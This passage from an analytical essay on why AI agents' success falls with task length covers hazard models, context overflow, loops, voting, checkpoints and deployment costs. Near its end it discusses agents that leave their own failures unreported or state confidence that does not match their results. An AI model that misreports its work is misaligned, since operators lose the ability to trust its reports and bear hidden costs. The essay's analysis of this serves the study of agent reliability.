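Here r = qσ²/τ² is the noise level, Γ is the gamma function, and γ(a, x) is the integral of t^(a−1) × e^(−t) from 0 to x. The table shows how q changes the shape, with lengths given as multiples of the 50% length.

| Length | Constant hazard | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 |
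|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 16% | 7% |
| 4 | 6% | 13% | 4% | 0.5% |

Success drops more sharply when there are more ways to go wrong. With q = 4, it falls from 99% to 50% when the task length doubles once. Success is high on short tasks because the model has to choose one token at each step, and internal error doesn't affect the text until it passes the threshold for changing that choice.

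The formula fits well across eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic results on ordinary addition. It also somewhat overestimates Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy when reversing short lists. In the dynamic-programming task, the model had to find the largest-sum subsequence with no neighbouring numbers. The prompt spelled out the whole procedure, so the errors can't have come from not knowing what to do.

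But Raju and Netrapalli inferred the attention errors from wrong answers rather than measuring attention. They also fitted r and q separately for each model and task, which makes a good fit easier. The improvement from labelling each digit in multiplication is better evidence than the fit, because labels should help a model attend to the right digits. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, is open, so researchers could check directly whether irrelevant digits gain influence as the numbers get longer.

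The explanation may also apply less to ordinary prose than to long strings of digits. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that 96% of the attention weight in Llama-3 falls on about 1% of the context, which leaves little for irrelevant text. Digits are much more alike than words, so irrelevant digits are probably harder to ignore than irrelevant words.

A predicted cliff also depends on how quickly errors are assumed to grow. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model from the physics of magnets, in which errors at different positions in an answer influence one another. This physics model produces a cliff if these influences build up faster than the answer grows. It produces no cliff with the scaling physicists normally use. The paper states that the faster growth is an assumption and does not follow from how attention works.

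### Longer contexts

If irrelevant tokens add to the error, models should do worse when given extra text, even if the task stays the same. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, doubling the length each time. Most models lost a similar number of points with each doubling up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some continued to decline gradually, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens.

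Other models' scores dropped abruptly between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7's fell from 30.1 to 7.0. Huang and colleagues call these drops cliffs. They are steep compared with the same models' results on shorter inputs, but not clearly steeper than a constant risk per token would produce. If the risk were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 66.4% would fall to 44% and 30.1% to 9%. Opus 4.5 did better than that and GLM-4.7 only slightly worse, though the comparison is rough because the scores combine several measures.

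Some of the decline comes from the test software, which cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's context window. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens would receive about three-quarters of a 256,000-token input. If a question depended on eight facts scattered at random through the text, all eight would survive the cut only about a tenth of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the drops beyond 128,000 tokens mix this effect with real weakness in handling long text.

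The harm also depends on what the model has to do with the text. GPT-5.2's retrieval score averaged 88 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 47 on inputs of up to 1 million. Its score for answering questions from documents fell from 75 to 31, but it still scored 98 at learning a classification from labelled examples. Cutting the middle out of the input could produce the same pattern, because a model can learn a classification without some of the examples but can't answer a question from a document without the passage that contains the answer.

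Not every test in *ATLAS* isolates the effect of extra text. In one, the model searches a network of linked points, and longer inputs contain larger networks, so the problem itself grows. The document questions isolate this effect better because their longer versions mostly add passages that don't contain the answer.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of research on agents' failures, describes similar evidence from an experiment that placed the same web tasks in a longer history of interactions. Success fell from 40–50% to below 10%, although the information the agents needed was still within the context window. Irrelevant text alone also made the model lose count in Serval's ledger. Mittal's test doesn't contradict this, because it cut useful history.

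Extra text alone can therefore cause failures, but these experiments don't show that a modest increase in irrelevant text can cause a sudden drop.

### Loops and lost goals

According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the web agents in that experiment failed mostly because they lost track of their objective and got stuck in loops, and less often because they couldn't find information. The survey also reports that coding agents in long conversations reread files, repeat tool calls that have already failed and write redundant summaries. All of this adds useless text to the context. If longer contexts make loops more likely, each loop could raise the chance of another, and the hazard would rise during a run.

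*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, which introduces the HORIZON benchmark, describes an agent that had to find the total of the latest cancelled order in an online shop. The agent repeatedly opened the order page, read the total, $365.42, and then went to the video games section without reporting it. At step 32 it wrote that it would report the total after visiting the video games section, and it was still in that section when it reached the 60-step limit.

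The study collected 3,132 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened tasks one level at a time. Success on website tasks collapsed after a few levels, while the agents lasted longer on operating-system and database tasks. On robot tasks, success dropped as soon as they got longer.

These differences are weaker evidence about the domains than they seem, because a level adds a different amount of work in each. In an operating system it typically adds one or two permission checks, but on a website it adds another complete task. The step limit probably matters too, since an agent that takes 25 steps per web task would run out during the third task even if it made no mistakes.

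The researchers also built the web and operating-system tests from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved perfectly, to make sure the starting tasks were possible. But this filter also favored tasks that were easy for that model. The added parts didn't go through it, so some of the initial drop may reflect harder material rather than greater length.

The table shows the success rate per task that would produce each robot result, assuming that the four levels combine one, two, three and four tasks.

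| Tasks combined | GPT-5-mini | Implied rate per task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Implied rate per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 41% | 64% | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 26% | 64% | 11% | 48% |
| 4 | 7% | 52% | 4% | 44% |

Judging by the rates, each level appears to have had only 27 attempts, but the first drop is far too large to be chance. If combining tasks made no difference, GPT-5-mini would succeed on 86% of pairs. Instead, its implied success rate per task falls sharply between one task and two, so the damage seems to come from combining tasks at all. After that, the rate per task changes much less, and the decline is fairly close to constant hazard.

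In one published plan, the agent directs the robot's right arm to pick up a cube and then to grasp a second cube without putting down the first. This mistake is impossible when there is only one cube to move. The agent also has to write the whole plan before the robot moves, so it can't see the problem and correct it. Here, the longer task adds a new kind of mistake, so success can collapse even if the model doesn't get worse or lose track as it goes.

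The researchers used a language model to classify the failures. It attributed 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's to planning errors. It attributed another 18% and 2%, respectively, to memory limits, meaning that earlier information had dropped out of the context or the agent's memory. The study concludes that planning errors and forgetting dominate failures on long tasks, but by its own counts, forgetting an instruction that was still in the context explains less than 5% of either model's failures.

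Those labels are uncertain. The judge agreed well with one human annotator on 40 failed runs, with a kappa of 0.84 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but two human annotators agreed less well with each other, at 0.61. Three of the published examples also describe an agent that suddenly abandons its task to count the files in the system folder /etc. Three agents are unlikely to choose the same distraction, so counting those files was probably part of the task. Some apparent losses of the goal may therefore be ordinary mistakes about when to do something.

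### Random and systematic errors

If an agent has lost its goal, does it consistently pursue a different one, or does it do something different each time? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by running models many times on the same questions. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

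In their measure for programming tasks, an attempt scores 1 on each automatic test it passes and 0 on each it fails. If the agent passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Incoherence is the variance's share of that error, p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. The error is therefore entirely systematic on a test the agent always fails and mostly random on one it usually passes.

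Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Lower success alone wouldn't cause this, because if an agent passed all tests at the same rate, its incoherence would fall as that rate fell. In programming, the rise means that a growing share of failures on longer tasks came from tests the agent passed on other attempts.

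The pattern also held within individual questions. On each question, attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more random. Length needn't be the cause, because an agent that wavers between several approaches might both take longer and give more varied answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

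In a simpler experiment, researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models' errors became more incoherent with every step. The smaller models eventually reached a point where they could no longer follow the correct path, and then stopped making progress. This breakdown happened during a run, in a system with a known goal and no long text to read.

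Larger models reduced systematic error faster than random error, meaning they learned what goal to pursue faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them, although they did not test this. They conclude that failures of advanced AI systems on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

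Most failures can still be systematic when the random share is larger. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third. If it had an even chance on each mixed task, its error-incoherence (the random share of its error) would be about 17%. Most of its error near the horizon was therefore systematic, which suggests that it failed more because it couldn't do particular tasks than because of bad luck during a run.

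The shape of the decline depends on more than whether errors are random. Reliability falls exponentially if each random error is fatal, but drops suddenly if the errors are small and matter only above a threshold.

### Which causes would produce a cliff?

A model's reliability drops suddenly only if something sharply raises its chance of failing at the next step. This happens most directly when a quantity that grows as the task gets longer crosses a limit.

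| Cause | Decline it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fatal slips, equally likely at every step | Exponential, with no cliff |
| Too much state to track | A cliff if the state grows with the task; otherwise it can be exponential |
| Internal errors that add up to a threshold | A plateau, then a steep fall that becomes more gradual |
| Text that overflows the context window | A cliff near the window's size if the missing text matters |
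| Irrelevant text within the window | Unclear, because most tests compare too few lengths |
| Loops | Exponential if the risk of entering one is constant; steeper if the risk rises |
| A new kind of mistake when tasks are combined | A single drop where combining begins, then a steadier decline |

When an agent gets stuck in a loop, its run may go from steady progress to none, but the success rate over many runs still falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If the agent has a 1% chance per step of entering a loop it never leaves, its success rate has a half-life of 69 steps, the same as if it had a 1% chance per step of making an immediately fatal error. A step limit can make the success rate drop sharply at a particular task length, even if the agent escapes its loops. For example, an agent that wastes a third of its steps can't finish a task that needs more than 40 useful steps under a 60-step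 limit.

Experiments could separate these causes by changing one quantity at a time. If the amount of state is responsible, adding steps without adding anything to track should leave the hazard roughly unchanged. If the internal-error explanation is right, adding irrelevant digits should make the model break down sooner, even when the number of steps and the state stay the same. A cliff caused by overflow should move when the context window changes, and one caused by a step limit should move when testers raise the limit.

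## Can the breaking point be moved or removed?

Making a model more accurate at each step stretches its success curve over longer tasks without changing the curve's shape. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the half-life about ten times as long, but doubling a task's length still squares the success rate. Larger models and extended reasoning both help mostly in this way, though extended reasoning also stopped the Qwen3 models from copying their own wrong totals.

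Catching errors can change how reliability falls as tasks get longer. If a system notices that a step has gone wrong and repeats it, the error adds some work but doesn't make the whole task fail. Longer tasks then take more work but needn't fail more often. This works only if the checks miss almost no errors, or if developers can make them stricter as tasks get longer.

### A million moves without an error

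Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, and their system worked as follows:

1. Each call to the model asks for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The model returns its move and the new position, which the software passes to the next call.
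2. The software asks for the same move several times and stops when one answer leads every other by k votes.
3. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. The model got about one move in 1,000 wrong in short answers, but about one in ten in answers longer than 700 tokens.

When Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves, the error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. Isolating the moves therefore kept the hazard from rising, and voting then lowered it. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability

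p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong.

| Required lead (k) | Errors after voting | Half-life | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 moves | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 690,000 moves | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 690 million moves | 99.9% |

For any fixed lead k, success still falls exponentially, but with a far longer half-life. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the half-life by about 1,000, so k needs to grow only very slowly as tasks get longer. A lead of 3 is enough for a million moves, and a lead of 4 for a billion. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of moves s, and the total cost grows with s × ln(s). Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the first three calls for each move accounted for nearly all of their cost.

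The method depends on keeping the subtasks small. By their cost formula, asking for 1,000 moves per call would nearly double the cost at this error rate, and asking for 10,000 would multiply it by about 15,000. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves almost never writes 10,000 correct ones in a row, so collecting enough correct answers for the vote would take a very long time.

### Where voting stops working

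The prompt supplied the strategy in this result, so the model only had to carry it out. The puzzle is also unusually easy to split into steps, because the next move depends only on the previous move and the position of the disks. By contrast, a change to a large program may depend on decisions scattered across many files, too many to pass to the next call in a few lines.

Meyerson and colleagues tried a version that splits problems by itself, choosing each split by vote. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit pairs right. This is promising, but multiplication has a standard method that divides it into small steps.

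Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If a model gets a particular move right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote with k = 3 picks the right move only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers that further. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as more samples from one model are added, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

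Even the Tower of Hanoi showed a hint of this problem. One move took 18 votes to settle. Meyerson and colleagues published two wrong answers for that move, and in both the model had read a stack from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

*LEAD* applied the same kind of vote to single moves by o4-mini in Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. The system solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour (143 moves), 16% with 12 (168 moves) and none with 13 (195 moves). Voting had worked for a million moves in another puzzle, but it failed here within 200 because o4-mini got a few of the moves wrong more than half the time.

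The remedy in *LEAD* gives the model slightly more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before, and the software votes on what these sequences imply for the disputed move. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Success rose to 100%, 56% and 76% for the three sizes. The method can't help when all the initial votes agree on a wrong move, because the software then accepts it without looking ahead.

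The hard moves differed from model to model, so mixing models might help too. In other kinds of work, though, models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the effect on a vote among agents that are each right 80% of the time. With the correlations it measured between open models from different families, the error rate would fall from 20% to between 4% and 18%, even with an unlimited number of voters.

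### The arithmetic of checkpoints

Voting suits short steps with one right answer. Two agents that each spend an hour on a program will rarely write identical code, so for such work it makes more sense to test each part and repeat the parts that fail.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours, in human working time. It completes an 8-hour task in 25% of attempts, so each success takes four attempts on average, or 32 hours of work. Now suppose the task splits into eight one-hour parts with a perfect check after each. The agent gets each part right 84% of the time and repeats only the failures, so the whole task takes about 9.5 hours of work. (It also takes about 9.5 checks rather than eight, because the failed attempts need checking too.)

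If a task of length T is split into parts of length d, and the half-life is h, the expected work is T × 2^(d/h) and the expected number of checks is (T/d) × 2^(d/h).

| Parts | Success per part | Hours of work | Checks | Total hours if a check takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 hours | 25% | 32 | 4 | 33 |
| 2 of 4 hours | 50% | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 4 of 2 hours | 71% | 11.3 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
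| 8 of 1 hour | 84% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 16 of 30 minutes | 92% | 8.7 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| 32 of 15 minutes | 96% | 8.4 | 33.4 | 16.7 |

One checkpoint in the middle of a task halves the work and needs no more checks than testing only the finished task. Beyond that, the best spacing depends on how long a check takes. Parts of about 18 minutes are best if a check takes one minute, about an hour if it takes 15 minutes, and about two and a half hours if it takes two hours.

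Checkpoints help more as tasks get longer, because they make the work per success grow in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially. A 40-hour task split into checked one-hour parts takes about 48 hours of work. Without checkpoints, the agent would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, which is about 41,000 hours of work per success.

Real checks miss some errors, however, so the success rate again falls exponentially with task length. If each check misses one bad part in ten, the agent delivers a correct result on 86% of 8-hour tasks and 47% of 40-hour tasks. Even these imperfect checks raise the half-life from 4 hours to 37.

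The calculation also assumes that every repeat has the same chance of success as the first attempt. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks in every run, and if one of the eight parts is like that, repeating it won't help. The checkpoint at least shows which part a person needs to do.

Repeating part of a task also requires undoing the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier state and resume with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and scaffolds. Saving the two together avoids the mismatch between history and environment that hurt agents' performance in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, but it can't undo effects outside the saved environment, such as an email that has been sent.

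### What a sound checker makes possible

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts wrong work. Mathematics has such checkers, and they allow models to produce very long work that is correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

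Without a checker, a model could make only about one error per 25 million lines if it were to have an even chance of getting every line right. When Lean checks the proof, an invalid step produces an error message, and the model can try again. The reliability of the finished proof then depends almost entirely on the checker.

The checking was also quick. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, one independent checker went through the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in under 28 minutes and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Two of the checkers the communities used come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

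A proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong theorem, so the communities compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that they matched. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). His checks also confirmed a shortened proof of 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November.

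No one could have checked a conventional paper in this way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page prose draft of a different proof, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. If they had found none, it would still have been unclear whether the proof was correct.

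The Lean proof shows that a result can be millions of lines long and still be correct in every line. It doesn't measure how far an agent can get alone, because Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work.

### Work without a cheap check

Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of task: those with a complete check, such as programs that come with tests; those with a partial check; and those with no check, where the system has to rely on the models' own judgement.

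Even partial checks can help a great deal. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which models plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and later reasoning models about 10%. The best system that combined critics with outside programs that check the constraints reached about 65%. The programs' checks are partial because they can cover whether a plan stays within its budget but not whether the traveller will enjoy it.

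Extra attempts may be wasted where no outside check exists. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. The agents often failed to identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

This loss can be large on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect checker could have reached that score. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

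### Summaries, folding and sub-agents

Besides checking for errors after they happen, developers try to prevent those caused by a long or cluttered history by shortening what the model sees. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can open a separate branch for a subtask. When the agent finishes the branch, the software removes its steps from the context and keeps only a short report.

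The table shows results for Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 150 web-research questions and 500 software repairs. Summarising and folding both used a 32,000-token window, which the agent could refill up to ten times.

| Method | Web research, untrained | Web research, trained | Software, untrained | Software, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
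| Full history, 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summarising when full | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with rewards designed for it | – | 62.0% | – | 58.0% |

Both methods clearly beat a small window that fills up, so they can move a breaking point caused by overflow. Without training, both did worse than keeping the full history in a large window. Folding beat the large window on both tests only after training with special rewards, and its lead on the software test was three tasks out of 500. The more certain benefit is that the agent needs only a tenth of the active context. *AgentFold* (2025) reports that with a similar method, the context grew only from about 3,500 to 7,000 tokens over 100 turns.

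Summaries can also do harm. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared model-written summaries with truncation, which drops the oldest material, on 147 tasks in which an agent operated simulated apps. With limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summarising or slightly better. At the tightest limit, summarising succeeded on 72.8% of tasks and truncation on 42.2%. Both did worse than keeping the full history, and the losses from summarising were greater on longer tasks.

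Shortening the history also made the agent less consistent, and it sometimes failed tasks that it had always solved before. Just after a summary, about 11 more of every 100 actions failed or were blocked than when the recent history was left intact. The summaries apparently preserved the facts but made it less clear where the agent was in the task. At the point where a run should end, the agent stopped in 45% of samples with a summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with a truncated history. Min and colleagues then improved the instructions for writing summaries. On another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, the new summaries gave better results than the full history.

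Truncation did so well in those tests partly because the agent could look up lost information in the apps. It does more damage when the history is the only record of what the agent has done, as in Mittal's ledger. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the software kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit the time limit.

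One compromise is to keep the agent's reasoning and actions but replace old tool outputs with a placeholder. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found this as efficient as model-written summaries for software agents. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the acting agent fixed and changed the model that wrote the summaries, which made a large difference to success on software repairs. Written notes lowered most models' scores on longer tasks in *Beyond pass@1*.

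### Training agents to recover

Developers can also train a model to repair its own errors. If an unrepaired error makes the task fail, raising the repair rate from the 52% that Duan and colleagues found to 76% would double the half-life.

*ReflectPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward agents for completing long tasks and for recovering from errors. It reports that the trained agents can find and correct their own errors "to some extent".

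*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports results separately for short and long tasks, which makes it possible to see whether the shape of the decline changes. It describes a model trained to plan a robot's actions from images and tested on 1,503 new tasks. One of the model's success scores rose from 11.7% to 23.3% on tasks with up to ten subtasks, and from 9.6% to 18.5% on longer ones.

Training roughly doubled the score at both lengths. The score on long tasks was 82% of the score on short ones before training and 79% afterwards, so the model became better at recovering, but its success still fell about as steeply with length. If training had worked mainly by lowering a constant risk of failure at each step, scores on the long tasks should have risen by a larger factor, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail. Qwen3.8-Max, an existing model, scored 24.2% on the long tasks,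 so a stronger model can still do better than one trained specifically to recover.

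## What does the shape of the decline mean for deployment?

An agent doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth using, as long as its successes pay for its failures. Suppose a success gains v and a failure loses c. With a success rate of S, the average result of delegating the task is S × v − (1 − S) × c, which is positive when

S > c / (v + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. Say a programmer asks an agent for a script that would save $60 of working time. If the script doesn't work, the programmer notices within ten minutes and has lost $10. The break-even rate is 10/70, or 14%. Now say a company asks an agent to change a live customer database. Success saves $500, and failure costs $49,500 in repairs and compensation, so the break-even rate is 99%.

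If the hazard is constant and the half-life is 137 minutes (GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks), the agent is worth using for scripts that would take a person up to 6.4 hours, but for the database change only if it would take a person two minutes or less. Work that short rarely saves $500, so the company probably shouldn't delegate the database change without a check.

### Why the shape matters most at high reliability

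The table shows the longest task an agent could do at each success rate if its 50% horizon is 137 minutes. The logistic and Weibull curves also match GPT-5's 80% horizon. The last column shows a hypothetical cliff, a Weibull curve with k = 10.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 122 minutes |
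| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 113 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 14 seconds | 90 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds | half a second | 71 minutes |

The choice among the first three curves hardly matters for the programmer's script, but it alters the answer for the database change by a factor of eight. A cliff-shaped decline would allow database tasks of an hour and a half.

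We can't tell from METR's data which column is right. Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same lengths for success rates between 20% and 80% and diverge outside that range. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, a much bigger gap than in the table, where both curves have to pass through the same two points. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Even the 80% horizon is uncertain, and a reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* gives its 95% interval for GPT-5 as 8 to 65 minutes.

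### Shorter tasks are not always safer bets

An obvious response to high stakes is to delegate only short tasks. But short tasks also save less, and a mistake in a short task can do as much damage as a mistake in a long one. Suppose each minute of human work saved is worth the same amount, and a failure costs a fixed sum whatever the task's length t. Delegation then pays only if the failure costs less than

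t × S(t) / (1 − S(t))

where the cost is counted in minutes of saved work. The table applies this to the same curves.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 197 minutes | 55 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 185 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |

Under constant hazard, shorter tasks are worth delegating even when each failure loses more time, up to a limit of 198 minutes per failure (the half-life divided by ln(2)). If a failure loses more than that, no task is short enough to be worth delegating. Under the other two curves, one-minute tasks are the worst ones in the table to delegate, because as tasks get shorter, the risk of failure shrinks more slowly than the work saved.

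If reliability stays high up to a certain task length and then drops sharply, shortening a task reduces the risk of failure much faster than it reduces the work saved. A short enough task is then worth delegating however harmful a failure would be. But real agents also make occasional errors on very short tasks, so some failures would still be too harmful to risk at any length.

### Known and unknown cliffs

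A cliff is therefore the best shape for an operator who knows the task length at which it occurs. With the hypothetical cliff in the first table, the agent succeeds on 99.9% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 71% under constant hazard.

The same shape is dangerous for an operator who doesn't know about it, because results on shorter tasks don't reveal the coming drop. Suppose a company runs 50 one-hour tasks on this agent. All 50 will almost certainly succeed, so the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate on such tasks is at least 94%. If it assumes constant hazard, it will expect a success rate of at least 84% on three-hour tasks, but the actual rate would be practically zero. On the Weibull curve that matches GPT-5, about a third of the one-hour tasks would already have failed, and the company would not have been tempted to try longer ones unsupervised.

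### Four dimensions of reliability

A success rate doesn't tell an operator everything about how an agent will behave in use. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase a request differently.
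- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm follows.

Fifteen models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the research questions in GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

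The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get a misleadingly high average.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

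These two ranges exaggerate the contrast, because a weak agent already scores well above zero on reliability. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency and the most accurate scores 0.85, while an agent with 50% accuracy scores 0.55.

The predictability results are more worrying for deployment. An operator might want to let an agent act alone when it reports high confidence and send other cases to a person. That requires the agent to be more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the tracker's most accurate agent reported higher confidence in the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best agent on this measure scored 75%.

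The most accurate agent also scored 0.81 on the Brier measure, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent with the same accuracy that reported 80% confidence every time would have scored at least 0.84.

None of this measures length directly, but GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and for most models the cost of a run became less predictable on the harder ones. This makes budgeting harder, and a fixed spending cap will stop some runs that would have succeeded.

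### Consistency in the newest models

Consistency tests also separate models that look similar on a single try. Kelly and colleagues scored models first on single tries, then on whether they got every attempt at a family of questions right. The best five models scored 96–98% on the first measure and averaged 86% on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

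Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. Testers can find the intermittent failures by repeating a question, but they need different versions of the question to find the consistent ones. For each of the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had only one troublesome version out of four, so testing a single version would usually have missed the problem.

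Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so everyday failure rates should be lower. The questions are also short, whereas an agent on a long task makes many such elementary judgements and may be unable to correct a wrong one.

### Failures that nobody reports

The break-even formula assigns every failure the same cost, but a failure that the agent reports is usually much cheaper than one that somebody discovers later. Suppose a success is worth $100, a reported failure costs $20 and an unreported one costs $1,000. If the agent reports 90% of its failures, the average failure costs $118 and the break-even success rate is 54%. If it reports only 20%, the average failure costs $804 and the break-even rate is 89%. With a half-life of 137 minutes, this drop in reporting shortens the longest task worth delegating from two hours to 23 minutes.

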